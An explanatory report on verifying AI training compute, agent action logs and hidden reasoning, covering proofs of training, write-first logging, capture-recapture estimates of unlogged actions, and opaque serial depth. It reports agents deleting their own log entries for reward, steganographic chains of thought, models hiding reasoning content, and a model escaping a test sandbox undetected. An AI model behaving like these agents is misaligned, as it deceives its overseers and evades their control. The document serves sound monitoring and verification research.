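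According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is harder to prove because it is long and often involves randomness, and because each step depends on the ones before. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Checking the proof is much faster. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop checked a combined proof of 10,000 steps in 132 milliseconds. At the reported 16.8 seconds of proving per step, producing the proofs one at a time would take nearly two days.

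*zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses "proof of training" to mean a proof that a committed model reaches a claimed score on text the auditor chooses. According to Xia and colleagues, the amount of computation the proof requires does not depend on the number of training steps. That makes it practical for large models, but the verifier learns only how well the model performs, not how much training produced it.

The most ambitious design for a complete training run comes from Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published in June 2026. It has four stages:

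1. Before training, the operator publishes a commitment to the training procedure, the data and the model's starting weights. The verifier commits to a secret random number that will later decide which parts of the run to check.
2. During training, the chips compute fingerprints of six arrays of numbers in every layer of the model at every step, and the operator publishes them in a hash chain. A *network tap*, a device that the verifier owns, fingerprints the traffic between servers.
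3. Once the chain is final, the verifier reveals the random number.
4. The operator reruns the selected steps and proves that the sampled numbers follow from the committed procedure. Where those numbers travelled between servers, they must also match the tap's record.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost of checking a 100-million-dollar training run on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Training would cost 2 to 10 per cent more, mainly because the chips must do their arithmetic in a fixed order so that a rerun gives identical numbers. Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost around 14,000 dollars. About 10,600 checks, only ten of them covering a complete step, would cost about 326,000 dollars in total. For comparison, they cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that earlier methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

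Most of this does not exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of fixed-order arithmetic on a 7-billion-parameter model, but the figures for proving are estimates. They expect a deployable prototype to take about three years and list 13 open problems. In particular, nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full language model's backward pass (the part of each training step that works out how to change the weights) in the number formats that chips use. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several sites, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

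The verifier does less work because it checks only a sample of the steps, but a sample can miss alterations. If the operator altered 1 per cent of the steps and the verifier checked 1,000 at random, the chance of missing every altered step would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the operator altered a single step out of 100,000, a sample of the same size would include it only 1 per cent of the time.

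### Why a proved training run can leave other work out

The design also includes a running total of computation, which the operator can prove stays under an agreed limit:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t),

where F_step(t) is the number of operations that the declared procedure needs for step t. The total therefore covers the declared steps. If the operator trains a second model on the same chips, that run has its own steps, and they never enter the sum.

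Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do have a way to detect extra steps in the declared run. Servers that train a model together exchange data at every step, so the tap's count of these exchanges should match the number of steps in the operator's chain. If the tap counted 110,000 and the chain had 100,000 entries, the verifier would know that something was missing from the chain. This check compares two numbers and needs no cryptographic proof. It works because someone other than the operator kept a record, which is also how the mail gateway exposed the fourth email.

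Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that without the tap, the operator could publish consistent fingerprints for "phantom computations" that never took place. The chips supposedly running them would be free for other work. Even the tap does not record traffic inside a server. If the thousand idle chips sat in servers of eight, each of the 125 servers could run a small job without sending anything to the others.

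Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking declared work and searching for undeclared work as separate tasks. An operator could hide or delete the certificate for a job, or use a malicious processor to give unlogged instructions to an honest chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* claims only that rerunning a declared workload confirms how "some compute was used". To learn anything about the rest, the verifier would have to compare the total proved work with what the machines could have done.

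### Which limits are theorems?

Some of these limits would remain however much the verifier could observe. Others depend on what the verifier can observe, or only on cost.

| Limit | Kind | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| No checker can decide for every program whether it will ever do unlogged work | Theorem | Allowing only restricted programs, or limiting their running time |
| No checker that is always right about T steps can be much faster than T steps on every program | Theorem | Letting the checker decline to answer |
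| Answers alone cannot rule out extra internal steps | Conditional on what the verifier sees | Evidence from inside the machine or about its use of power and time |
| A proof of one computation cannot rule out another | Conditional on what the verifier sees | Independent evidence about the rest of the machine's capacity |
| Random checks can miss a single altered step | Practical | Checking more steps |
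| Proving a very large training run costs too much or lacks working tools | Practical | Cheaper proofs and solutions to the open problems |

The first two limits matter most to someone who has to approve a program before it runs, such as a firm that lets an agent write and run its own code. The firm can accept only code in a restricted language, which means rejecting some harmless programs, or it can let the code run and block forbidden operations as they occur. In the case of the idle cluster, the hour is already over, and the verifier's problem is having no record of what the chips did.

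## Can the actions missing from an agent's logs be prevented or counted?

An operator can prevent some gaps in an agent's log by not letting the agent act until the log entry is on disk. If entries have already gone missing, an auditor can sometimes use the overlap between two incomplete logs to estimate how many. Both approaches work for actions such as payments and emails, which pass through software that could record them. They work much better against accidents, such as a crashed database or a full queue, than against an operator who wants to hide something.

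### Write the record first, then act

If a system approves an action first and records it afterwards, a crash between the two steps leaves an action with no record. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, concludes that no system can answer before it has stored anything and also guarantee that the record will survive a crash.

The system that Shaw tested stores the record first. When an agent wants to refund 450 dollars, four things happen:

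1. A client library, the code that connects the agent to its tools, asks a decision service whether the refund may go ahead.
2. The service checks the request against the firm's policy.
3. The service adds its decision to a hash chain in a database and waits until the database has written the entry to disk.
4. Only then does the service answer. If it can't write the entry, it returns an error and no decision.

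The firm chooses what the library does after an error. If the library *fails closed*, it blocks the refund. If it *fails open*, it writes a marker to a local file showing that a call ran without a decision, then lets the refund through. The library fails open by default.

Shaw tested the service in 70 runs, sending 30 requests a second. Every run except five controls included a fault partway through, such as a crash, a frozen program, a network cut or a full disk. The clients kept their own list of the answers they received. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, and each decision had exactly one entry in the chain. The service refused another 29,166 requests, mostly during the faults, and the rest got no answer.

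If those decisions were independent trials, a standard rule would put the rate of missing entries below 3/125,112, or about 1 in 42,000, with 95 per cent confidence. Shaw doesn't claim this bound, because the risk is concentrated in the fraction of a second around each fault and most kinds of fault occurred only five times.

The chain lists decisions, so Shaw ran a further test of 17,810 calls to see which ones ran. No call set to fail closed ran without a recorded approval. Among the calls set to fail open, 103 ran without a decision, and each left a marker. Another 65 left both a marker and a decision because the decision arrived after the library had stopped waiting. An auditor who added up markers and decisions would count those 65 calls twice.

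*Janus* (2026) applies the same rule to agents that move money. In a test on a lending workflow, the language model approved six loans above its limit. An ordinary agent paid out all six, while Janus refused them and kept a record from which an auditor could rederive each refusal.

Waiting for each log entry to be written slows the system down. In Shaw's tests at low load, writing the entry took about 45 per cent of the server's time for each decision. Each hash depends on the previous one, so entries for the same chain have to queue. Each write blocked the chain for about 13 milliseconds, which limits it to about 77 entries a second. A single customer's chain sustained a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99 per cent of requests within half a second. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each exchange with the database, the system completed only about one decision a second.

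These figures come from one laptop. Waiting for the disk took only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds, so better software could raise the limit. Waiting for the disk slowed Beshane's prototype much more, from 27,193 requests a second to about 242.

### Recorders that let the agent carry on

Many recorders drop entries under load, because a firm may not want its agents to stop whenever the log is unavailable. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder that by default never blocks the agent. If it drops events, it notes the loss in a file sealed with the rest of the record, so a reader at least learns that events are missing.

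General-purpose logging software drops entries too. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, a specification for software monitoring, sets a default queue size of 2,048 records, and the software discards new records when the queue is full. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes an optional limit on how many decisions the policy software logs each second, and the software drops the log entries for any decisions over the limit.

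PayPal had this problem with the gateway that carries its staff's and applications' requests to language models. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) reports that the first version kept usage records in a queue in memory and lost them without warning when the queue filled up, a server shut down or a client disconnected early. PayPal now takes the records from the access log of the proxy that handles the traffic, where a crash can lose only the last few seconds of entries. The gateway's busiest workload reaches 60,000 requests a minute, about 17 times what one of Shaw's chains sustained on a laptop. At that volume, a firm might reasonably prefer a small, known loss to waiting for every record to be written.

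Even a system that always writes the log entry before the call runs protects only the calls that pass through it. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder guarantees the integrity of the events that reach it, but they say that completeness is not a goal. Shaw assumes that every call goes through the decision service and that the operator is honest. A dishonest operator could delete the newest entries before the next signed checkpoint, and in Shaw's exports up to several hundred entries at a time were not yet covered by one.

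### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applies a method called *capture-recapture* to the logs of AI agents. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose an agent spends a day updating customer records and sending emails. Its *telemetry*, the records that software sends out about its operation as it runs, contains 90 actions. The *end state*, here the contents of the database and the outbox at the end of the day, shows 60. The end state omits any action that the agent later overwrote or undid, such as the first of two changes to the same address. An auditor matches the two lists and finds 54 actions in both.

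Telemetry therefore caught 54 of the 60 actions in the end state, or 90 per cent. If it also caught 90 per cent of all the agent's actions, then its 90 entries represent a total of 100. In general, the estimate is

N̂ = (T × E) / B,

where T is the number of actions in telemetry, E the number in the end state and B the number in both. Here that gives 90 × 60 / 54 = 100. The two lists together contain 90 + 60 − 54 = 96 different actions, so an estimated four are in neither.

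| | In the end state | Not in the end state |
|---|---|---|
| In telemetry | 54 | 36 |
| Not in telemetry | 6 | 4 (estimated) |

The estimate for the empty cell can also be calculated directly, as 6 × 36 / 54 = 4.

This calculation assumes that the lists are *independent*, meaning that telemetry is equally likely to catch an action whether or not the end state shows it. If telemetry instead caught 90 per cent of the actions in the end state but only 60 per cent of the others, the 36 actions found only in telemetry would represent 60 actions instead of 40, and the true total would be 120. The auditor would have the same two lists, so the formula would still give 100. Any reason to believe that the lists are independent therefore has to come from knowledge of how the system works.

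### A test with real losses

Theodoro ran five studies, registering the method and the standard for success before each. The first four simulated the loss of entries from complete logs of working agents. In the fifth, real logging software lost the entries.

In the fifth study, two programs that shared no numbering replayed sessions in which AI agents had handled support tickets. The programs that made the calls produced one telemetry log, the servers that received them produced another, and both logs passed through relay programs. In the main condition, the test script killed both relays at the same time and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. A separate ledger recorded the true count, which was between 316 and 353 actions per run. On average, 6.8 per cent of the actions were missing from both telemetry logs and from the end state.

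One outage affects both telemetry logs, so Theodoro merged them into a single list and used the formula above to compare it with the end state. Each estimate came with a 95 per cent interval, a range that should contain the true count in about 95 of every 100 runs if the assumptions hold. A standard interval includes every total whose log-likelihood, a measure of how well it fits the data, is within 1.92 of the highest value. But an outage removes many neighbouring entries at once, which makes the estimate less certain than scattered losses would, so Theodoro multiplied 1.92 by a factor of at least 1. This factor grows as the pattern of entries varies more between sessions.

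The interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 97 per cent. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but set 23 aside under rules fixed in advance, most of them from when the laptop was going to sleep or running on battery. If those 23 count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, or 90 per cent. The registered standard required the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate to be at least 90 per cent. The result meets that standard on 277 runs but not on 300. Counting all 23 as failures is probably too harsh, because 20 of them left a full record and the interval contained the true count in 19 of those.

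The estimate was typically wrong by about 4 actions. Counting the different actions that appeared in any of the lists typically missed 22.

The result depended on using the end state. When Theodoro compared only the two telemetry logs with each other, the interval contained the true count in just 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. Both logs had lost many of the same entries in the same outage, so they agreed closely and little seemed to be missing.

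With the end state included, the independence assumption held well on average. The end state showed 59.6 per cent of the actions that both telemetry logs had lost and 60.4 per cent of the rest. It showed only 44 per cent of the actions from the first fifth of a session, which later work often overwrote, but 81 per cent of those from the last fifth. The two overall rates were close partly because the sessions started at different times, so each outage hit sessions at different stages and the differences between stages largely cancelled out. Theodoro calculates that if the outages had removed only actions from the first fifth, the estimate would have been too low by about a third of an action for every action lost.

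Each run also drew its 24 sessions from the same pool of 72, so the runs provide less evidence than 277 unrelated runs would. Theodoro could not determine how much less.

### Failures that the estimate does not reveal

At least 90 per cent of the intervals were meant to contain the true count. In the simulated studies, Theodoro found four problems that can make the share fall below that.

| Problem | What Theodoro simulated | Intervals containing the true count | Without the problem |
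|---|---|---|---|
| Inexact matching | The auditor matches entries by what the action did, without an exact identifier | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| A channel that no log itemises | One logged call to a batch tool carries out many actions | 75.9% | 94.9% |
| Loss that depends on the action | Telemetry loses a fifth more of the actions that the end state cannot show | 18.7% | 95.2% |
| Loss in blocks | Logs lose 12 consecutive actions together | 55.9% | 95.2% |

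Inexact matching causes errors because two different actions can have the same effect, and the auditor may mistake their entries for two records of one action. The result for office tasks was just below the target, and the first set of random draws had met it. On infrastructure tasks, however, only 40.1 per cent of intervals contained the true count.

The batch tool mattered so much because the agent used it for 86 per cent of its actions. When Theodoro gave the logs a separate entry for each of those actions, the interval worked again. Widening the interval, as in the live test, also fixed the result when entries were lost in blocks, but it made the interval 2.5 to 3 times as wide.

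An auditor cannot detect any of these problems from the output. For example, when the extra loss fell on actions that the end state could not show, most intervals missed the true count but were barely wider than before, so the estimate would still look precise.

### Six conditions for using the method

Theodoro therefore sets out six conditions to check in the design of the system before relying on an estimate:

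1. No trusted counter that numbers every action is available. If there is one, the auditor can simply read the total.
2. The auditor can match entries exactly, for example by an identifier that the model cannot change.
3. At least two logs itemise every channel through which the agent can act, and no log loses a whole batch as one.
4. One of the records is of a different kind from the others, such as the end state alongside telemetry.
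5. The actions that the other logs lose together are as visible in that record as the rest.
6. The interval allows for loss in blocks.

Theodoro's software can check part of this from a description of which logs cover which channels, but it can't verify the description. The third condition is particularly hard to establish because the auditor must know that no other channel exists, which is another universal negative, like the claim that no email can bypass a gateway.

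### When a sequence counter works better

A simpler method is to number the actions and look for gaps. If entries 1, 2, 4 and 7 reach the auditor, then 3, 5 and 6 are missing. Any entries lost after number 7 leave no gap, so the auditor has to estimate those separately.

In Theodoro's simulations, when entries disappeared independently, the counter's interval contained the true count in 94 per cent of trials and was about a third narrower than capture-recapture's. When the chance of losing an entry depended on the action it recorded, the counter succeeded in 95 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent for capture-recapture on the random draws used in that comparison.

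But the counter misses any action that bypasses it. When 5 per cent of actions bypassed the gateway that assigned the numbers, the counter's interval contained the true count in only 0.2 per cent of trials. The interval from capture-recapture, which could also use the end state, contained it in 93 per cent. The counter failed in every trial where log entries were lost in blocks.

In the live test, the counter's interval contained the true count in 34 of 277 runs. Capture-recapture gave a closer estimate than the counter in 223 of the 277 runs, but this isn't a pure comparison of methods because the counter did not use the end state.

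### Deliberate omissions and computation without a trace

Capture-recapture works better for accidental losses than for deliberate ones, because a failed relay loses entries regardless of their content, while someone hiding an action can choose which entries to remove. Suppose the agent in the earlier example also sent ten emails that it kept out of telemetry and deleted from the outbox. The lists would still contain 90 and 60 actions, with 54 in both, so the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 110.

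A careless operator that deleted 9 of the 54 shared entries from telemetry but left the end state unchanged would be easier to catch. The estimate would rise to 81 × 60 / 45 = 108, and the auditor would find 15 actions in the end state that were missing from telemetry, instead of 6.

Theodoro cites experiments by Qin and colleagues in which agents deleted entries from their own logs when asked to, and without being asked when this raised their reward. The live test of capture-recapture included no such behaviour. In an earlier study, Theodoro told an agent how its actions would be counted and asked it to make the count too low. The agent found no new way to hide actions, but it had only one session and no inside knowledge of the system. Forged entries are a more serious threat. When Theodoro simulated forging 5% of the entries in all three logs, none of the intervals contained the true count.

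An auditor who doubts the independence assumption can allow for a limited error. Let Γ be the true number of missing actions divided by the estimated number. In the example with a true total of 120, 24 actions are missing and the estimate is 4, so Γ is 6. In about half of the live runs, Γ was between 0.83 and 1.29. If an auditor has good reason to think Γ is between 1 and 1.5, the estimate of 4 missing actions becomes a range of 4 to 6. But an operator who can hide actions from both lists can make Γ as large as it likes. The adjustment also can't correct an estimate of zero, because zero multiplied by any Γ is still zero.

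Even a good estimate gives only the number of missing actions, so an auditor could not tell from it whether one of the four was a 900-dollar payment.

The method can't count events that have no chance of appearing in one of the lists. The hidden training job on the idle cluster would appear in neither the workload log nor the record of network traffic, so the two lists could match perfectly and give an estimate of zero missing jobs even though the job ran. Power readings can't serve as one of the lists because they measure total electricity use and have no individual entries to match against the log.

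The same limit applies to reasoning that a model never writes down. Comparing the operator's and the supplier's copies of the chain of thought could reveal text missing from one copy, but not how much reasoning happened only in the activations.

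## How much reasoning can a model do without writing it down?

Most current language models can do billions of calculations without writing anything down, but only a limited number of them one after another. The limit comes from the *transformer*, the design nearly all of these models share. Anyone who knows a model's design in detail can work out an upper bound on this number without running the model. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is 11,662 successive steps before the reasoning has to pass through a written token.

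An auditor who knows which model an agent ran and has every token it wrote could use this bound to say how long a line of reasoning might be missing from its chain of thought. The bound would not help if the operator let the model reason at length in a second run and then deleted the text, because that run is an unlogged workload.

### Why long reasoning passes through the text

A transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, in order. In a model with 60 layers, layer 30 can use what layer 29 computed for the current token and all earlier ones, but nothing from layer 31 or above. After layer 60, the model picks its next token, which goes back in at layer 1. If the model first reaches a conclusion in the last layers, the early layers can work on it only if the model expresses it in a token.

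Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that overseers can therefore look for signs of intended misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. They also warned that this opportunity is fragile and that developers' decisions could remove it.

The limit applies only to steps that must happen in sequence. Adding up eight invoice lines takes seven additions, but a computer can finish in three rounds by doing four at once, then two, then one. In contrast, a computer has to calculate the hashes in a hash chain one by one, however many chips it has.

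A transformer can do a lot of computation within each round. A common rule of thumb is that a model does about two operations per parameter for each token, or about 54 billion for Gemma 3 27B. That averages more than four million operations in each of 11,662 successive steps. The model could compare an invoice with many earlier ones in parallel, give weight to the supplier's name, and write only "approved".

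### How to count the steps

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this argument quantitative. A model's *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through an intermediate step that people can read.

Counting layers would not give a consistent measure, because people disagree about what makes up a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the model down into a *circuit*, a network of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function f, so its depth is that of the shallowest one:

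Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (the longest path in C).

The size of C may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters in the model. Without this condition, a huge table listing the right output for every input would count as a circuit, and a model that reasons in many steps could appear shallow.

The next step is to mark which values in the whole computation count as readable, usually the input and output tokens. The model computes each readable value u from other readable values by some function fᵤ. The model's opaque serial depth is the largest Depth(fᵤ) over all readable values u.

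Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably infeasible. But any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the model's program describes one such circuit. The algorithm starts at a readable value and works backwards through the operations that produced it, ending each branch when it reaches another readable value. At each operation, it adds that operation's depth to the depth of the deepest branch behind it. A sum of n numbers counts as log₂ n steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs.

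Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. As its last step, each hidden unit applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

1. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies ReLU (1 step). The four units work at the same time, so the layer adds 2 steps.
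2. In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies the four results by weights (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
3. The output unit multiplies four values by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network does 47 operations, but at most nine of them have to run one after another.

### Bounds for Gemma 3 and for other designs

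Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for four Gemma 3 models, with T as the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Upper bound | At the longest text it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The length of the text hardly affects the bound. For the largest model, doubling the length adds only 20 steps. Calculating a bound by hand can take several hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that does it in seconds from the model's code. The program's bounds are about 28 per cent higher than those calculated by hand, because it misses some ways to make the circuit shallower.

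Other designs let information travel further without becoming text. A *recurrent network* passes its internal state directly from one token to the next. In *latent reasoning*, the model feeds its final activations back into the first layer instead of converting them into a token. Let L be the number of layers, D the number of activations in each layer's output, and T_cot the number of reasoning steps before the answer. The example below uses 60 layers, 4,096 activations, a text of 131,072 tokens and 10,000 reasoning steps. The figures leave out constant factors, so they should only be compared with one another.

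| Design | How the bound grows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | L (log T + log D) | 1,740 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | about 1.6 million |
| Latent reasoning in a transformer | L × T_cot × (log T + log D) | 17.4 million |

There may be no useful bound on how much hidden reasoning a model with a private memory can do. If it can store activations and repeatedly read them back, process them further and store the result, a single stored item can accumulate any amount of reasoning over many conversations. Memory kept as ordinary text does not have this effect.

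### DiffusionGemma: 28.6 times or 1.1 times

The bound can change greatly depending on which steps count as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma is a *text diffusion model*, which starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises them all together, up to 48 times, instead of writing from left to right. Each revision passes the current tokens to the next, along with a list of numbers for each position that blends the likely tokens. Where the draft contains "approve", for example, the blend might also give some weight to "reject".

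*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives two upper bounds on the model's depth, depending on whether people can read the intermediate states passed between revisions. If they can't, the longest hidden path runs through all 48 revisions and the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the 21,235 for the comparable Gemma 4 model. If they can, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the larger bound is about three times too high for a typical answer.

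To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues restricted each blend to either its eight most likely tokens or the tokens with a probability above 3 per cent. Neither restriction lowered the model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests. They then examined the tokens on 800 prompts from real users. Most of those above a probability threshold matched or resembled the final text at the same position or nearby. Many of the top eight were hard to interpret, because late in the process the model often assigns most of the probability to one token and the other seven are fairly arbitrary.

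This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma doesn't need a hidden channel to perform well, but weaker evidence that the unrestricted model never uses one. An operator who wanted to rely on the lower bound could run the restricted version, although the probabilities of the remaining tokens could still carry some information. Engels and colleagues also caution that different training, such as a lot of reinforcement learning, could make the intermediate states much harder to read.

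Their figures also cast doubt on an earlier finding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program had given a bound of 4,096 for a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, compared with 11,268 for the similarly sized Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But the Gemma 4 model with a bound of 21,235 is also a mixture of experts, and the larger Gemma 4 31B, which isn't one, has a bound of only 13,750.

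### A stricter standard for what counts as readable

Engels and colleagues could test DiffusionGemma's intermediate states only because the model already existed. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a standard that a company could apply before training. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a step as readable only if it meets three conditions:

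- The model first learned to produce its outputs at that point by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Those outputs are tokens whose meaning comes from that training. Lists of activations, blends of several tokens and newly invented symbols don't qualify.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data, for example as a code for its own activations.

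They also rule out training that passes corrections backwards through the readable step as if it were another internal layer. Such corrections could gradually turn the tokens into whatever works best as input to the next layer, regardless of what the tokens mean to a person.

DiffusionGemma's blends fail the second condition, so Redwood Research classifies it as a high-depth model. An earlier version of the paper, from September 2026, gives the reasoning. Redwood welcomes attempts to interpret such internal states, but it doubts that interpretation can fully replace a written chain of thought and expects it to work less well on larger models.

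In another respect the standard is lenient, because it counts a chain of thought as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, since nobody can know before training how garbled the text will become. An auditor can therefore learn from their measure how far a model can compute between tokens that began as human language, but still has to check whether anyone can follow those tokens.

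For a standard transformer, Redwood gives a rule of thumb:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. The 60-layer example comes to 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. If the same model did 1,000 steps of latent reasoning, its depth would be 4.92 million. In a *looped transformer*, which sends each token through the same layers several times, the depth grows in proportion to the number of loops. Some models that look recurrent are shallower than they seem. Mamba, for example, normally passes a hidden state from token to token, but a parallel calculation with only slightly more depth than a transformer gives the same result.

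Among open models that write out a chain of thought, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000. For closed models, outsiders depend on what companies disclose. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. Both could be true, since going through the layers twice would double the depth. Redwood considers even a doubling substantial, equivalent to years of ordinary growth in model size.

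### What models can do without visible working

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

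One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times estimate the problems' difficulty, and they don't mean that the model did 40 minutes' worth of human reasoning steps.

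*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks ("CoT" means chain of thought). In September 2026, the researchers ran Astra on 37 sets of problems and told it to answer immediately. On 31 of the sets, the answer was a single token, so all the reasoning had to fit within the opaque depth of one pass through the model. Astra did at least as well as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets.

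| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The researchers also estimated the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human would need to do the tasks that the model gets right half the time. Their best guess for Astra is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Before Astra, the median forecast from the same line of research was that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

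The estimate is uncertain because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the sets and the suite has too few long tasks. A curve fitted to the 31 single-token sets gives a horizon of two and a half hours, which the researchers found implausible. They added ten imaginary sets of very long tasks and assumed Astra would score zero on them, which lowered the figure to about 19 minutes. Removing the sets that had become too easy gave 9 minutes. The direct comparison between the two models doesn't depend on these choices and is more reliable.

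### A bound on depth is not a measure of ability

The upper bound depends only on a model's design. A copy of Gemma 3 27B with random weights, which can't reason at all, has the same bound as the trained model, 11,662. So a company could make a model much better at unwritten reasoning without changing the bound.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) provides evidence that this happens. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought improves as its *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in ordinary text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Companies work hard to lower perplexity because lower perplexity generally makes models more capable. Some design changes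 also improved this ability to reason without a chain of thought, which fits Redwood's concern about depth.

The bound can still exclude some kinds of hidden reasoning. Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, a computer can solve some problems in reasonable time that no shallow circuit can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of decisions whose results are partly random. A model therefore probably can't do much planning of this kind in a single pass. But these theorems describe how difficulty grows with problem size, and they don't establish which plans are too long for a depth of 11,662. The real limit may also be well below the bound.

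Another objection is that the bound doesn't account for parallel work. Some experiments on Astra used *filler tokens*, which give a model more text to process but no information about the problem. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77 to 89 per cent, probably because each extra token gives the model another column of layers in which to compute. The opaque serial depth hardly changes, though, because it grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

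An auditor could have a log of every token in such a run and still see only a mathematics question, a list of numbers and an answer. Filler doesn't always help, though. It made no difference on the lookup task, where Astra already had a perfect score, and ten filler tokens lowered the score on a test of strategic reasoning by 14 points.

### Does the written reasoning mean what it says?

The depth calculation assumes that the tokens marked as readable are in fact readable. Suppose the invoice agent writes "the amount matches the order", but its choice of words also encodes a note to itself about the supplier. This is *steganography*, hiding one message inside another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that transformers can in principle do this without being detected. If none of the tokens in a 10,000-token chain of thought were readable, the bound on depth for Gemma 3 27B would rise from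 11,662 to about 117 million.

Researchers have proposed two ways to judge whether a step is readable. One is to look at how the model learned to produce it, an approach Redwood developed further. The other is to test whether someone who sees only the text can answer questions about what the model did. For example, an experimenter adds a hint to some prompts and asks a reader to tell from the chains of thought which prompts had it. A harder test is to ask the model to hide something from the reader while solving a problem that it can't solve without written reasoning. In 2025, models struggled to do this.

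Candid written reasoning can be a very useful record. In one part of the September experiments, Astra had to detect sabotage by other agents, again without reasoning in text. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of harmless cases, it caught 54 per cent of the sabotage when it saw only the agents' actions and 99 per cent when it could also read their chains of thought.

AISI's results show how a monitor that sees only actions can fail. 凤凰网 reports a test in which models tried to leave a simulated *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what they can do. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with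 its safeguards switched off.

The evidence on whether models write candidly has become less reassuring over the past year. In December 2025, OpenAI found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable", especially when they reasoned at length. In March 2026 it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. But when AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did so more successfully than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test relied on explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

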